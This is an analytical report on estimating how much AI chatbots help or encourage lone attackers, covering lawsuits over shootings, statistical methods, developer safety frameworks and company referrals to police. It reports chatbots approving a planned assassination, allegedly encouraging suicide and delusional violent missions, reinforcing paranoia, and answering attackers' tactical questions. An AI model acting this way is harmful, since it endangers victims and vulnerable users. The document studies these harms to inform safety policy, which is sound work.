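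The Florida plaintiffs include a student who survived being shot (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*) and the widow of one of the men who died. The widow argues that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A judge could accept OpenAI's arguments on duty or free speech and end a case without deciding whether the chatbot made any difference, so a dismissal on those grounds would not be evidence that uplift was small.

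In September, OpenAI also argued that a court in British Columbia should hear the Tumbler Ridge cases, saying the shooting raised questions about the province's police, mental health care, gun rules and schools. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the motion. The argument is about where to hold a trial, but it also lists other possible causes of the shooting.

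An attack can have several necessary causes, so finding other causes doesn't necessarily make the chatbot's role smaller. A family may die in a house fire because of a dropped cigarette, a dry sofa and a broken smoke alarm. If any one of these had been different, the family would have survived, so each was necessary. Similarly, failures by police or doctors and help from a chatbot could all have been necessary for an attack.

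### Encouragement in real cases

In the best-known early case, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot he had created on Replika, a companion app. When he told it that he was an assassin and described his plan, it replied approvingly. He pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years.

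These messages are direct evidence of approval, and approval from something he treated as a girlfriend could plausibly have strengthened his resolve. The app is less likely to have given him the idea. The court also heard that he had tried to join the armed forces to get near the royal family, and psychiatrists described serious mental illness. Nobody can tell from the messages whether he would have turned back without the app.

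A lawsuit filed in March 2026 about Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide, alleges that Google's Gemini exploited his emotional attachment to it and sent him on delusional missions. The suit alleges that on one mission he was armed and close to carrying out a mass attack near Miami International Airport, and that Gemini then encouraged his suicide. According to Mother Jones, Google responded that its safeguards "generally perform well" but that AI models are not perfect.

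If the suit is accurate, Gemini gave him a reason for violence as well as approval for it, which would make it more plausible that he would not have gone to the airport without the chatbot. But the account comes from one side of a lawsuit, and people with delusions have long built them around television programmes, neighbours and strangers. A court would need the whole conversation and his medical history to judge whether Gemini started the delusion, worsened one he already had, or became part of one that would have grown anyway.

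Mother Jones describes two more cases in which a chatbot may have affected a man's willingness to do harm more than his knowledge of how to do it. In Connecticut, a lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the paranoid beliefs of a man who killed his mother and himself. In Pittsburgh, a man who admitted stalking and threatening 11 women had treated ChatGPT as a therapist and best friend, and used it to justify his thinking.

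People who work in threat assessment also see cases that never become public. Andrea Ringrose, a practitioner in Vancouver, told the magazine that she and others are seeing "facilitated fixation". Fixation is a growing preoccupation with a person, a cause or a grievance. She said that vulnerable people look for validation of their feelings, and a chatbot gives them that along with practical research. Within minutes, she said, they can make a plan that they could not have made alone.

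Another assessor, with psychiatric expertise, described about half a dozen recent cases. He said that technical information from a chatbot gave insecure people "a feeling of power, of getting away with something". On this account, a single answer can both help someone practically and encourage them. A fact available in any library may not make a person any more able to carry out an attack, but may still make them feel capable.

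These observations come from experienced people who can interview the person, his family and his colleagues, so they have much more evidence than someone reading a log. But they meet only people who have already worried somebody. They don't see the users a chatbot calmed down, or the many who asked it disturbing questions and then lost interest. Ringrose's claim about what people could not have done alone is also a professional judgement, not a measurement.

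One of the assessors told the magazine that individual cases don't necessarily prove that the technology alone can cause violence, because a shooter's motives and behaviour usually have multiple influences. Several assessors nevertheless considered chatbots unusually good at speeding up violent thinking and planning. Both opinions can be right, since a chatbot may speed up an attack that has other causes.

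### Collections of cases

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of more than 30 cases and 70 deaths linked to AI. Everytown for Gun Safety, an American gun control advocacy group, covered the subject in a 2026 report. Collections like these can show what attackers ask and which products they use, and help researchers find cases that deserve closer study. They are much less useful for working out how many attacks chatbots cause.

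A case normally enters a collection of chat records only after someone attacks or gets caught, investigators look for chatbot records and find some, and a court or a journalist makes them public. Each step removes cases for reasons unrelated to uplift. The collection will miss an attacker who used a chatbot and deleted everything, and a man who planned an attack, got a firm refusal from a chatbot and gave up.

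The number of cases in a tracker would rise even if chatbots had no effect on the danger, as more people use chatbots and more detectives check for them. Suppose half of the young men in a country use a chatbot regularly. If chatbots neither help nor encourage anyone, about half of the young men who attack will have used one. Many of them will have asked about violence, because people tend to ask chatbots about whatever is on their minds.

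A collection can also miss real harm. Investigators may not ask for chatbot records when they already have a confession and a weapon, and a model running on the attacker's own computer may leave no record with any company. Chatbots were therefore probably involved in more attacks than any list shows, but the number of attacks that would not have happened without a chatbot could be much lower than the number listed.

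Death totals need particular care because a few attacks can dominate them. Eight victims died in the Tumbler Ridge attack, while nobody died in the Finnish stabbing. The total also depends on whether the compiler counts attackers, since the only person who died in the Las Vegas explosion was the man who caused it. Most importantly, a link shows only that an attacker used a chatbot and that people died. A tracker could record the same link for phones, cars or search engines, which far more attackers have used.

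A better collection would list the source of each claim, the type of help sought, whether the chatbot refused, and whether investigators found that the attacker had used the answer. It would also include cases where investigators examined a suspect's devices and found no chatbot use. Without those cases, a reader can't tell whether attackers use chatbots more than other people of the same age.

### What is missing from the logs

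Even in the most closely examined cases, outsiders see only part of the record. In September 2026, British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The following month, OpenAI went to court to challenge a demand for documents from the province's privacy commissioner (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

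On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the chat records in the lawsuits. OpenAI had opposed this, citing privacy, the continuing police investigation and an American law on electronic communications. The judge was not persuaded, and noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy.

However, the judge granted the plaintiffs' request to keep conversations about making explosives and other weapons out of public view. This is sensible, because publishing them could help another attacker. As a result, the public will be able to read much of the evidence on encouragement but not some of the most important evidence on tactical information. Outsiders can't check whether an answer was correct, or easy to find elsewhere, without reading it. The court or an independent expert could check the answers in private and publish only the conclusion.

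Lawyers also present chat records selectively. Plaintiffs' lawyers quote the most shocking answers, and the company's lawyers count its refusals. Neither method shows the order of events or what share of dangerous requests the chatbot answered. Assessing uplift requires the entire conversation, because a request to explain a word in a manual might have mattered more to the plan than a violent fantasy.

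A complete log from one company would still leave out what an attacker learned from other chatbots, books, forums and friends. Reporters have published a lot about what these attackers typed into ChatGPT but very little about what they typed into search engines during the same weeks. Without the search history, readers may wrongly assume that the chatbot, the most newsworthy source of information, was also the main one.

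### How to read a chat log

An investigator with the full record could get much closer to estimating uplift by taking four steps for each chatbot answer that might have mattered.

The first step is to put the attacker's chatbot messages on the same timeline as his purchases, searches, practice, travel and anything he wrote or told other people. The timeline can show that he had chosen his target before he mentioned it to a chatbot. It can also show a burst of preparation just after an exchange. That would suggest the exchange helped him but wouldn't prove it, since he may have asked the question because he was already about to prepare.

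Next, the investigator should find out whether the attacker used the answer. Asking the question shows only that he was interested. If a chatbot told him that a building was busiest at noon and he attacked at 9 a.m., he probably didn't rely on the answer. If he did exactly what the answer described, he may have followed it, or he may have already planned to do the same thing.

Then an expert should check whether the answer was correct and applied to this person's circumstances. A wrong answer could waste the attacker's time or make his attack fail. In that case the chatbot reduced the harm, even if it is shocking that it answered.

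The last step is to test whether a search would have supplied the same information in time. Investigators could ask perhaps 20 people of about the attacker's age and education to look for it with a conventional search engine, under the same deadline. Ideally they would use search results from the date of the attacker's chats, without AI-written summaries. Experts would be poor subjects because they know which words to type. If 19 of the 20 found the answer, the chatbot probably added little, but if only two did, the argument that the information was public would be much weaker.

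For dangerous technical information, investigators could substitute a harmless question of similar difficulty.

These steps work better for tactical information than for encouragement. To assess encouragement, an investigator can check who first raised the idea of violence, whether the chatbot challenged it, and whether the person's language and behaviour changed after particular replies. But the search test has no equivalent here, because no volunteer can reproduce that person's state of mind.

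### Probability of necessity

After reviewing the chat record, someone still has to judge how likely it is that an attack that followed chatbot use would not have happened, or would have taken a different form, without the chatbot. This likelihood is called the probability of necessity.

If a trial has shown how much a chatbot raises the chance of success, there is a simple way to estimate this:

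*probability of necessity = (ratio − 1) ÷ ratio*

The ratio is the chance of success with the chatbot divided by the chance without it. At a ratio of 1.4, the result is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29%.

The earlier boiler example shows why. With web search alone, 10 of 100 people repaired the boiler, and with a chatbot as well, 14 of 100 did. About ten of those 14 would have succeeded without the chatbot, so it was necessary for the other four, or 29% of the 14. In this example, the chance that a chatbot makes the difference is therefore 4% for someone who is about to try and 29% for someone already known to have succeeded with one.

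The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- The ratio of 1.4 is accurate, and applies to this kind of person and task.
- The people with and without a chatbot were otherwise alike.
- The person would have made the attempt anyway.
- The chatbot never spoiled an attempt that would have worked without it.

For lone attackers, the first assumption is very shaky because nobody knows the ratio for a shooting. The figure of 1.4 matches the pooled estimate from the eight-week laboratory trial, which had a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The formula gives 62% at the top of that range and a negative number at the bottom, which would mean that the chatbot prevented more successes than it caused.

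Random assignment justifies the second assumption in a trial, but a comparison of real attackers who used chatbots with those who didn't would lack that justification.

The third assumption leaves out encouragement. Suppose a chatbot makes a certain kind of person 1.2 times as likely to attempt an attack and 1.4 times as likely to succeed in one. A successful attack is then 1.68 times as likely, and the probability of necessity rises to about 40%. If the chatbot instead reduced attempts by a fifth, the combined ratio would be 1.12 and the probability only about 11%. A chatbot's effect on attempts, which no weapons trial has measured, could therefore matter as much as the effect on success that the trials do measure.

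If the fourth assumption fails, 29% is too low. In one version of the boiler example, the chatbot helped eight people who would otherwise have failed and misled four who would otherwise have succeeded. The ratio is still 1.4, but eight of the 14 successes, or 57%, depend on the chatbot. If the other assumptions hold, the formula gives the smallest share compatible with the ratio.

The 29% is also an average. In the version where only ten of the 100 people gained anything, those ten account for five of the 14 successes, and four of the five depended on the chatbot. The chance that a success depended on the chatbot is then 80% for those ten people and zero for the other 90, so the average is wrong for every individual.

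Civil courts usually ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm. By this formula, that would require a ratio above 2. A ratio of 1.4 would normally fall short unless evidence about the particular attacker raised it. Courts can use such evidence, so an attacker's chat log may matter more at trial than a laboratory average.

We can learn little about cause from the total number of deaths linked to chatbots. By the same arithmetic, if the probability of necessity were 29% for each of 70 deaths, the expected number that would not have happened without a chatbot would be about 20. At 5%, it would be three or four. Neither percentage comes from the cases themselves, and the choice between them changes the estimate more than adding another ten cases would.

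### The method applied to the Florida shooting

The Florida State University case is the easiest to work through because it has the best published timeline. The accused has not been convicted on the evidence described here, and the analysis assumes only for the sake of argument that the person who sent the messages carried out the attack.

| Type of question | Was the answer used? | Was it correct? | Would a search have supplied it in time? |
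|---|---|---|---|
| Public reaction and legal consequences | Unclear, and more relevant to motive | Partly a matter of opinion | Mostly |
| Busy times at the student union | Possibly | Unclear | Probably, or he could have known as a student |
| Operating a shotgun | Unclear | Unclear for his model | Probably, even within minutes |

The question about the shotgun looks the most damaging because of its timing. The answer was necessary to the attack only if he used it, could not have found it another way in time, and would not have attacked without it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance he used the answer. If he did, there is a 10% chance he would not have found it by searching on his phone, and if he had not found it, there is a 20% chance he would have called off the attack. The chance that the answer was necessary is then the product of the three, or 1%.

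The last of these numbers is low because he reportedly also had a handgun, and police believed it was the gun that killed and wounded people. Without the answer he might have left the shotgun behind, but that would have changed the form of the attack more than its result. All three inputs are guesses, and someone else could reasonably choose higher ones. Doubling all of them gives 8%, still far below the 50% above which the answer would more likely than not have been necessary.

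The chatbot's answer about busy times is harder to assess. A student would already have a rough idea, but the chatbot may have made him more confident. Investigators could compare the time it gave with the time of the attack, and check whether he had first considered other times or places. If he changed his plan to match the answer, the chatbot may have affected how many people were nearby, even if the shooting would have happened anyway.

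This analysis doesn't cover whether ChatGPT encouraged him. More than 200 messages, some about suicide, could have influenced him more than any fact about a gun or a building. To judge that, investigators would need to know whether he had decided on an attack before he first mentioned one to ChatGPT, how it responded when he mentioned suicide, and what he did in the hours after each of those conversations.

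## From help for one attacker to harm across a population

A chat log concerns one attacker. A government deciding how much to worry about chatbots needs an estimate for everyone who might attack, and the simplest one multiplies four numbers:

*extra harm per year = people intent on attack × share who use a chatbot for it × change in their chance of success × harm per successful attack*

In an invented example, 200 people in a country set out to attack each year, and half of them use a chatbot to prepare. Using it raises an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 14%, and each successful attack kills four people. The chatbot therefore adds four successful attacks a year to the 20 that would have happened anyway, and the extra harm is 200 × 0.5 × 0.04 × 4, or 16 deaths a year.

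### Known terms and guesses

| Term | What the evidence provides |
|---|---|
| People intent on attack | Very little, because people who give up rarely appear in any database |
| Share who use a chatbot for it | Individual cases, but no representative figure |
| Change in the chance of success | No published trial for shootings, stabbings, vehicle attacks or simple bombs |
| Harm per successful attack | Reasonable averages for past attacks |

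In the 171 American mass public shootings that Schildkraut and colleagues studied, 734 people died and 1,257 were injured, an average of 4.3 deaths per shooting. But this average may not fit the extra attacks. If a chatbot mainly helps incompetent people who would otherwise have failed, their attacks may kill fewer people than usual. A chatbot could also make capable attackers deadlier, and the product doesn't include that added harm because it holds the harm per attack fixed.

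A little algebra removes one of the guesses. The number of people intent on attack, multiplied by their chance of success without a chatbot, is the number of attacks before chatbots existed, which researchers can count. So:

*extra attacks per year = attacks per year before chatbots × share who use one × (ratio − 1)*

The ratio is again the chance of success with a chatbot divided by the chance without it. In the example, 20 × 0.5 × 0.4 gives the same four extra attacks, without requiring the number of people who wanted to attack.

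The result now depends heavily on the ratio. The eight-week laboratory trial gave a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which in this example would mean anything from about three fewer attacks a year to 16 more. That trial studied laboratory biology, so the true ratio for a shooting could lie outside this range.

A chatbot could also change how many people attempt an attack by encouraging or discouraging them. If it also made its users 1.2 times as likely to attempt one, the four extra attacks would become about seven. If it talked a fifth of would-be attackers out of trying, there would be about one extra attack.

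The formula also assumes that chatbot users would have succeeded as often as everyone else without the chatbot. Suppose the 100 users are mostly beginners with a 5% chance of success, while the other 100 people have a 15% chance. There are still 20 attacks without chatbots, but a ratio of 1.4 now adds only two. Beginners might have a higher ratio, which would increase the number of added attacks.

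### Counts that measure different things

Schildkraut and colleagues identified 370 mass public shootings in the United States from 1999 to 2024, or about 14 a year. They counted shootings that killed or injured several people at one or more public or populated places within 24 hours, if the attacker chose the victims and places at random or for their symbolic value. They excluded gang violence and terrorism.

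Peterson and colleagues' database, by contrast, has 170 perpetrators over 54 years, or about three a year. It starts in 1966 and includes only shootings that killed at least four people.

Cengiz and Karademir's worldwide dataset contains an average of about 62 lone-actor terrorist attacks a year from 2010 to 2024, including attacks with knives, vehicles and bombs as well as guns.

A real effect of chatbots could fall outside all of these definitions. The Florida State University gunman killed two people and wounded six, so his attack would meet the broader American definition but not the one that requires four deaths. The Finnish school stabbing would meet neither, and a terrorism database would include it only if the compilers found an ideological motive. Of the four cases with the most detailed chat records, only the Florida shooting would belong in either American series.

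### How large a rise would show

Attack counts vary by chance. If a country averages 20 attacks a year and nothing changes, about one year in three will still have fewer than 16 or more than 24. To tell a real rise from this variation, researchers need several years of data before the change and several after it. With the same 80% power and 5% false-alarm risk as in the trials, the approximate number of years needed on each side is:

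*years = 7.84 × (a + b) ÷ (b − a)²*

Here *a* is the average yearly count before the change and *b* is the average after it. Detecting a rise from 20 to 30 requires 7.84 × 50 ÷ 100, or about four years of data before the change and four after. The figures below are illustrative.

| Rise from 20 attacks a year | New yearly average | Years needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | About 1 |
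| 50% | 30 | About 4 |
| 20% | 24 | About 22 |
| 10% | 22 | About 80 |

The four extra attacks caused by the chatbot in the earlier example are a 20% rise. A rise of that size would take 22 years to detect, even though the extra attacks would kill 16 people in each of those years. Detecting a 10% rise would require a "before" period that began in the early 1940s.

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so by December 2026 there had been about four years for an effect on the number of attacks to appear. In principle, that is just long enough to detect a 50% increase. If the number of attacks stayed flat, that would therefore be weak evidence that chatbots have no effect.

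Real counts vary more than the formula assumes. The 171 shootings that Schildkraut and colleagues studied closely ranged from one a year, in 2000 and 2004, to 13 in 2018. The variance is nearly twice what chance alone would produce if the average were constant. With that much variation, detecting a 50% rise would take about seven years of data on each side of the comparison instead of four, and detecting a 10% rise would take about 150.

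Comparing only a few years of the same series can mislead. It has 11 shootings in 2022, six in 2023 and three in 2024, but some mixture of chance, other changes in society and missing records is a more likely explanation for the decline than ChatGPT preventing shootings. The 171 include only shootings with identifiable warning behaviour, and investigators may not yet have released much about the recent ones.

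### Why deaths are a noisier measure

The deaths in one attack are not independent events, so counting casualties instead of attacks helps less than their larger number suggests. A single attack can also account for much of a decade's deaths. Anders Breivik's 77 victims more than doubled the average for untrained attackers in the European database.

Suppose that in a typical year, 19 attacks kill two people each and one kills 40. That one attack accounts for just over half of the deaths, so whether it happens in December or January changes two years' totals. If attacks became 50% more common but no deadlier, researchers would need about 22 years of death totals from before the increase and another 22 from after it to detect the change. If they counted attacks instead, they would need four years from each period.

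Researchers still need to measure casualties, because a chatbot might make attacks deadlier without making them more frequent. They could report the number of attacks and the average deaths per attack separately, and check whether the result holds without the deadliest attack.

### Other causes of a rise or fall

Even a clear rise after 2022 would not show that chatbots caused it. In the United States, gun access is an obvious alternative explanation. The shooters in Schildkraut and colleagues' data had owned their guns for an average of 430 days, so a surge in gun sales one year could lead to more shootings the next.

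Copycat attacks are harder to deal with. If one widely reported attack inspires two more, a single original cause adds three attacks to the count. This clustering makes yearly totals more erratic and could by itself produce a run of bad years that happens to coincide with the arrival of a new technology.

Changes in policing can hide an effect. If chatbots led to more plots but the police also became better at stopping them, the number of completed attacks might not change. Changes in reporting can also make an effect appear where none exists, because newer cases leave more digital traces and researchers find more of the kind that older databases missed.

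When one state changes its gun laws and its neighbour doesn't, researchers can compare the two. Such comparisons are harder for chatbots because they reached most countries within months, and the countries that block them differ from the rest in many other ways.

Pooling countries raises the count to 62 attacks a year, at which a 10% rise would take about 27 years to detect instead of 80. But about half of those attacks are in Israel and the Palestinian territories, so a change in the conflict there could easily move the worldwide total by more than 10%. Analysts would need to separate the pooled count carefully by region.

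### Outcomes that might reveal more

Attackers' choice of method is a more specific indicator of chatbots' effect than the total number of attacks. Chatbots probably help much more with home-made bombs than with knives, whereas a general rise in anger or a fall in policing would probably affect both kinds of attack. A rise in bombings with no rise in stabbings would suggest that chatbots had contributed. But the numbers are small. If two of the 20 attacks a year are bombings, detecting a doubling would take about 12 years of data from before chatbots and another 12 from after.

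Researchers could instead look at how often bombs kill anyone. In the European database they rarely did, even when the people using them had manuals. A sustained change in that rate among people who built a device alone would come closer to measuring uplift than any count of attacks, but researchers would still have to check whether the builders had used a chatbot.

Planning time would show whether chatbots speed attackers up. As with test scores, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63 people in each group. By coincidence, Schildkraut and colleagues could date the planning of 63 perpetrators, but they had to go through 26 years of shootings to find them. Chat logs will make planning easier to date. But if a log shows the first sign of planning months before any purchase or remark to a friend, planning will appear to take longer than it used to, even if attackers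 are moving faster.

The share of plots that the authorities foil is also ambiguous. Better advice could reduce it by helping attackers avoid discovery, while chat records could raise it by helping the police. A stable share might mean that neither happened or that the two effects cancelled out. The share also doesn't cover plots that people abandoned.

A case-control study would avoid some of these problems. Researchers would compare attackers with similar people who did not attack and ask whether more of the attackers had used chatbots. If 50% of the comparison group and 70% of the attackers had used them, about 90 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. At 20 attacks a year, it would take under five years to reach that number of attackers. If the shares were 50% and 60%, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group, which would take 19 years.

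Choosing the comparison group is difficult. Most of the general public has no grievance that might lead to violence. People whom threat assessment teams investigated would be more like the attackers, but the teams also intervened, which may be why these people didn't attack.

The studies of convicted terrorists suggest that people ask tactical questions because they have already decided to attack, so a difference between attackers' questions and other people's would not show that the answers helped. Researchers would learn more by comparing people who asked similar questions but were treated differently, for example because a company tightened its safeguards between one month and the next. These people did not choose which version they used, so the two groups should be fairly similar. Attacks would be far too rare at one company to use as the outcome, but researchers could see whether people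 who got a refusal came back with a more developed plan or dropped the subject. Only the companies have the records to do this, and people who moved to another chatbot would look as though they had given up.

### How much uplift should count

A threshold for one person's uplift doesn't translate directly into a tolerable amount of harm. In the invented example, each percentage point added to chatbot users' chance of success causes four more deaths a year, so a rule that ignored increases below 10 points could ignore almost 40 deaths a year.

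For comparison, suppose only two people a year set out to make a biological weapon and one of them uses a chatbot. If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, each percentage point the chatbot adds to that person's chance of success adds an average of 100 deaths a year. This is the main reason for developers to concentrate on biology, and it is a good one, although the numbers of attackers and deaths are both guesses.

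Developers' published frameworks set their thresholds by the severity of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and studies nuclear and radiological threats as a research category.

To become a tracked category, a risk must also be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause the outcome with tools from about 2021. This resembles the objection that the information was already public, but it excludes fewer risks because OpenAI also considers the scale, the cost and who the attacker is. Bomb-making by someone who could never have managed it alone might qualify as net new, but it would still fail the severity test because a lone attacker with a conventional weapon does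 not kill thousands.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, sets a much lower threshold. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. Breivik's attacks killed more than that. But the company applies this definition to four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. None of them covers shootings or ordinary explosives.

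Counting by incident also leaves out harm that accumulates across incidents. The chatbot in the example would cause its 50th death in the fourth year, even though no incident it contributed to killed more than four people.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets misuse thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and measures uplift against a baseline without generative AI. In April 2026 Google added a lower level for harm that is "significant but not severe". The only kind of misuse this level covers so far is CBRN weapons, but Google says it may add others. Such a level would suit conventional attacks better than a threshold designed for catastrophes.

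Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May, and also has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Heath (2026) compared the three companies' frameworks in *Closing the Gap* and found that none treats terrorism and violent extremism as a distinct risk. OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists, but as potential users of weapons in the categories it already tracks.

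All three companies do ban terrorist use of their products, and OpenAI states that its other safety measures address many less severe harms. A tracked category adds a capability level, set in advance, at which the company must act. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the Astra model required stronger safeguards before release because OpenAI judged that it had reached the highest cyber level. The companies have no comparable level for a model that becomes good at helping beginners plan a shooting.

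OpenAI has been revising its safety rules in response to cyber risk. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company decided on the rewrite in August after Astra came close to that cyber level.

Government testing has similar priorities. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism notes that a US executive order of June 2026 called for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The agreements between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the large AI companies cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Heath finds no separate category for terrorism in the EU's code of practice for AI models or in the published plans of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests for criminal misuse more generally. A bill in Congress would require an assessment of terrorists' use of AI every year for six years,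 but would not require developers to do any testing.

### A separate test for terrorism

Hadley argues that terrorism needs a separate test because money and attention in AI safety go to speculative disasters, while people are already using chatbots to prepare attacks. He contrasts this with governments' usual struggle to take unlikely catastrophes seriously enough. A model can pass every test on biological weapons and still help someone plan a stabbing, so he doubts that testers will cover terrorism if they treat it as part of another category.

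Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin are wary of devoting attention to AI-assisted terrorism because counter-terrorism agencies have limited money and staff, and whatever they spend on it is unavailable for other work. The researchers consider AI-enabled cyberattacks by hostile states and organised criminals a potentially much greater danger.

They also warn of an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Hearing about a danger makes it seem more plausible, so people talk about it more, and the belief grows without new evidence. Their examples are the fear that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction, which helped justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and later warnings of devastating cyberterrorism, made while terrorists were killing people with knives and vehicles. They write that nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive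 cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

Both sides argue that imagined threats divert resources. Hadley thinks imagined catastrophes take them from work on terrorism, and Glazzard and colleagues think imagined AI terrorism takes them from the rest of counter-terrorism. Both sides also agree that terrorists prefer cheap, simple and familiar tools, but Hadley argues that a downloaded model without safeguards is now such a tool.

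Their real disagreement is over whether chatbot-assisted attacks are still hypothetical. The cases from Las Vegas to Tumbler Ridge show that attackers use chatbots, which makes the comparison with terrorist cyberweapons weaker. But Hadley's count of more than 70 linked deaths doesn't show that chatbots caused any of them, and Glazzard and colleagues are right that such a figure can spread much faster than its qualifications.

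Testing costs little, which is a stronger argument for Hadley. His organisation paid for its own pilot, which graded fewer than 2,500 answers. A developer could run something similar on each new model for a tiny fraction of what it spends on training, without taking any detectives off other work. Heath goes further and proposes regular exercises with outside experts, a system for sharing intelligence about misuse, and permanently funded staff in government AI institutes. Heath runs a company that works on such testing and also consults for OpenAI and Anthropic. These proposals may be worthwhile, but Glazzard and colleagues' objection applies more strongly to them, because some of the people and money would come from existing security budgets.

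A separate category would not need a threshold at which a company must halt a release, and nobody knows the ratio for conventional attacks well enough to set one. A developer could begin by publishing, for each kind of attack, how much its model adds to a web search, and commit in advance to running a trial with human participants if that amount rises sharply from one model to the next. The trial would use harmless stand-in tasks. It would cost far more than grading answers, so it makes sense to reserve it for bomb-making and other technical work, where a lack of information is most likely to be the obstacle.

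## Chatbot conversations as a source of warnings

A chatbot that helps someone plan an attack may also expose him, because the company that runs it usually keeps a record of what he typed. The chatbot's net effect is the number of attacks its help adds minus the number that people prevent because of these records.

In the invented example from the previous section, 100 would-be attackers use a chatbot, which raises the number who succeed from 10 to 14. If the company's warnings let police stop four of those 14, the chatbot has no net effect on the number of attacks. The share that warnings must stop to cancel out the chatbot's effect is (ratio − 1) ÷ ratio, the same formula as for the probability of necessity, which gives 29% for a ratio of 1.4 and 50% for a ratio of 2.

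A chatbot can refuse to help someone plan violence, and the company that runs it can still report the person who asked, so the warnings don't justify letting it help.

### Confiding in a chatbot

Telling a chatbot about a planned attack resembles leakage, since the attacker puts his intent into words that somebody could find. A chat log may also be more informative than most leakage, which is often vague, because it can contain months of detail.

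Chatbot conversations differ from social media posts mainly in who sees the warning signs. Anyone who sees a worrying post can report it, but as Mother Jones points out, most chatbot activity is visible only to the AI companies. A friend might know that the person has just lost his job, or could ask what he meant, while a company's reviewer has only the text. But friends often keep quiet, whereas a reviewer is paid to read the messages and has a procedure to follow.

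Chatbots add warnings when they elicit plans that people would otherwise have told nobody, but warnings may be lost when someone confides in a chatbot instead of a friend. It isn't known which is more common.

Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, provided the parents' accounts are linked to the teenager's (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The alerts don't cover adults or teenagers whose accounts aren't linked.

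### What OpenAI did before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems for detecting misuse flagged the account of the future Tumbler Ridge shooter, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). She had described scenarios involving gun violence. Mother Jones reports that a group of staff debated whether to notify the police, and that company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. The company banned the account but did not refer her to the police.

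Lawsuits filed in September 2026 by teachers, students and a principal who were at the school allege that the safety team recommended a referral and that leaders vetoed it to protect the company's reputation, according to The Straits Times. The suits also allege that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. No court has ruled on these claims. The chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised publicly for not reporting the account.

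The attack came eight months after the ban, so the leaders may have been right that it wasn't imminent. This shows a weakness in testing for imminence. In cases where researchers could date the planning, mass shooters planned for about ten months on average, and someone who talks to a chatbot early in that period will rarely seem about to act. The test works best in the last days before an attack, when there is least time to respond.

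The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either, because she opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. The company began contacting Canadian police two days after the attack. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by sending the person to another chatbot. Whatever the motive, by banning the account without a referral, OpenAI lost the ability to monitor an account it already knew was worrying and gave nobody else the chance to take over.

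In late February 2026, OpenAI told Canadian leaders that it had made its criteria for referring cases to the police more flexible. Under its August 2025 policy, reviewers could refer cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Under the new rules, a case can qualify even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026) reports the company's statement that it would have referred the shooter to the police under these rules.

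That assurance is hard to test, because whoever applied the new rules to her messages already knew what she had done. A referral also might not have prevented the shooting. Local police already knew of other worrying behaviour, and one more report might have led only to a visit.

### Referrals since the change

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Automated systems scan users' messages and behaviour. Trained staff read what the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation, and can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. A small number of cases get a longer investigation, and the company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Because the risk must still be "imminent", whether the company notifies the police depends heavily on how flexibly the reviewers interpret that word.

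OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about one for every four million users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not say how many concerned specific people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including any particular figures.

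OpenAI supported its claim about plots by linking to news reports of two cases. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

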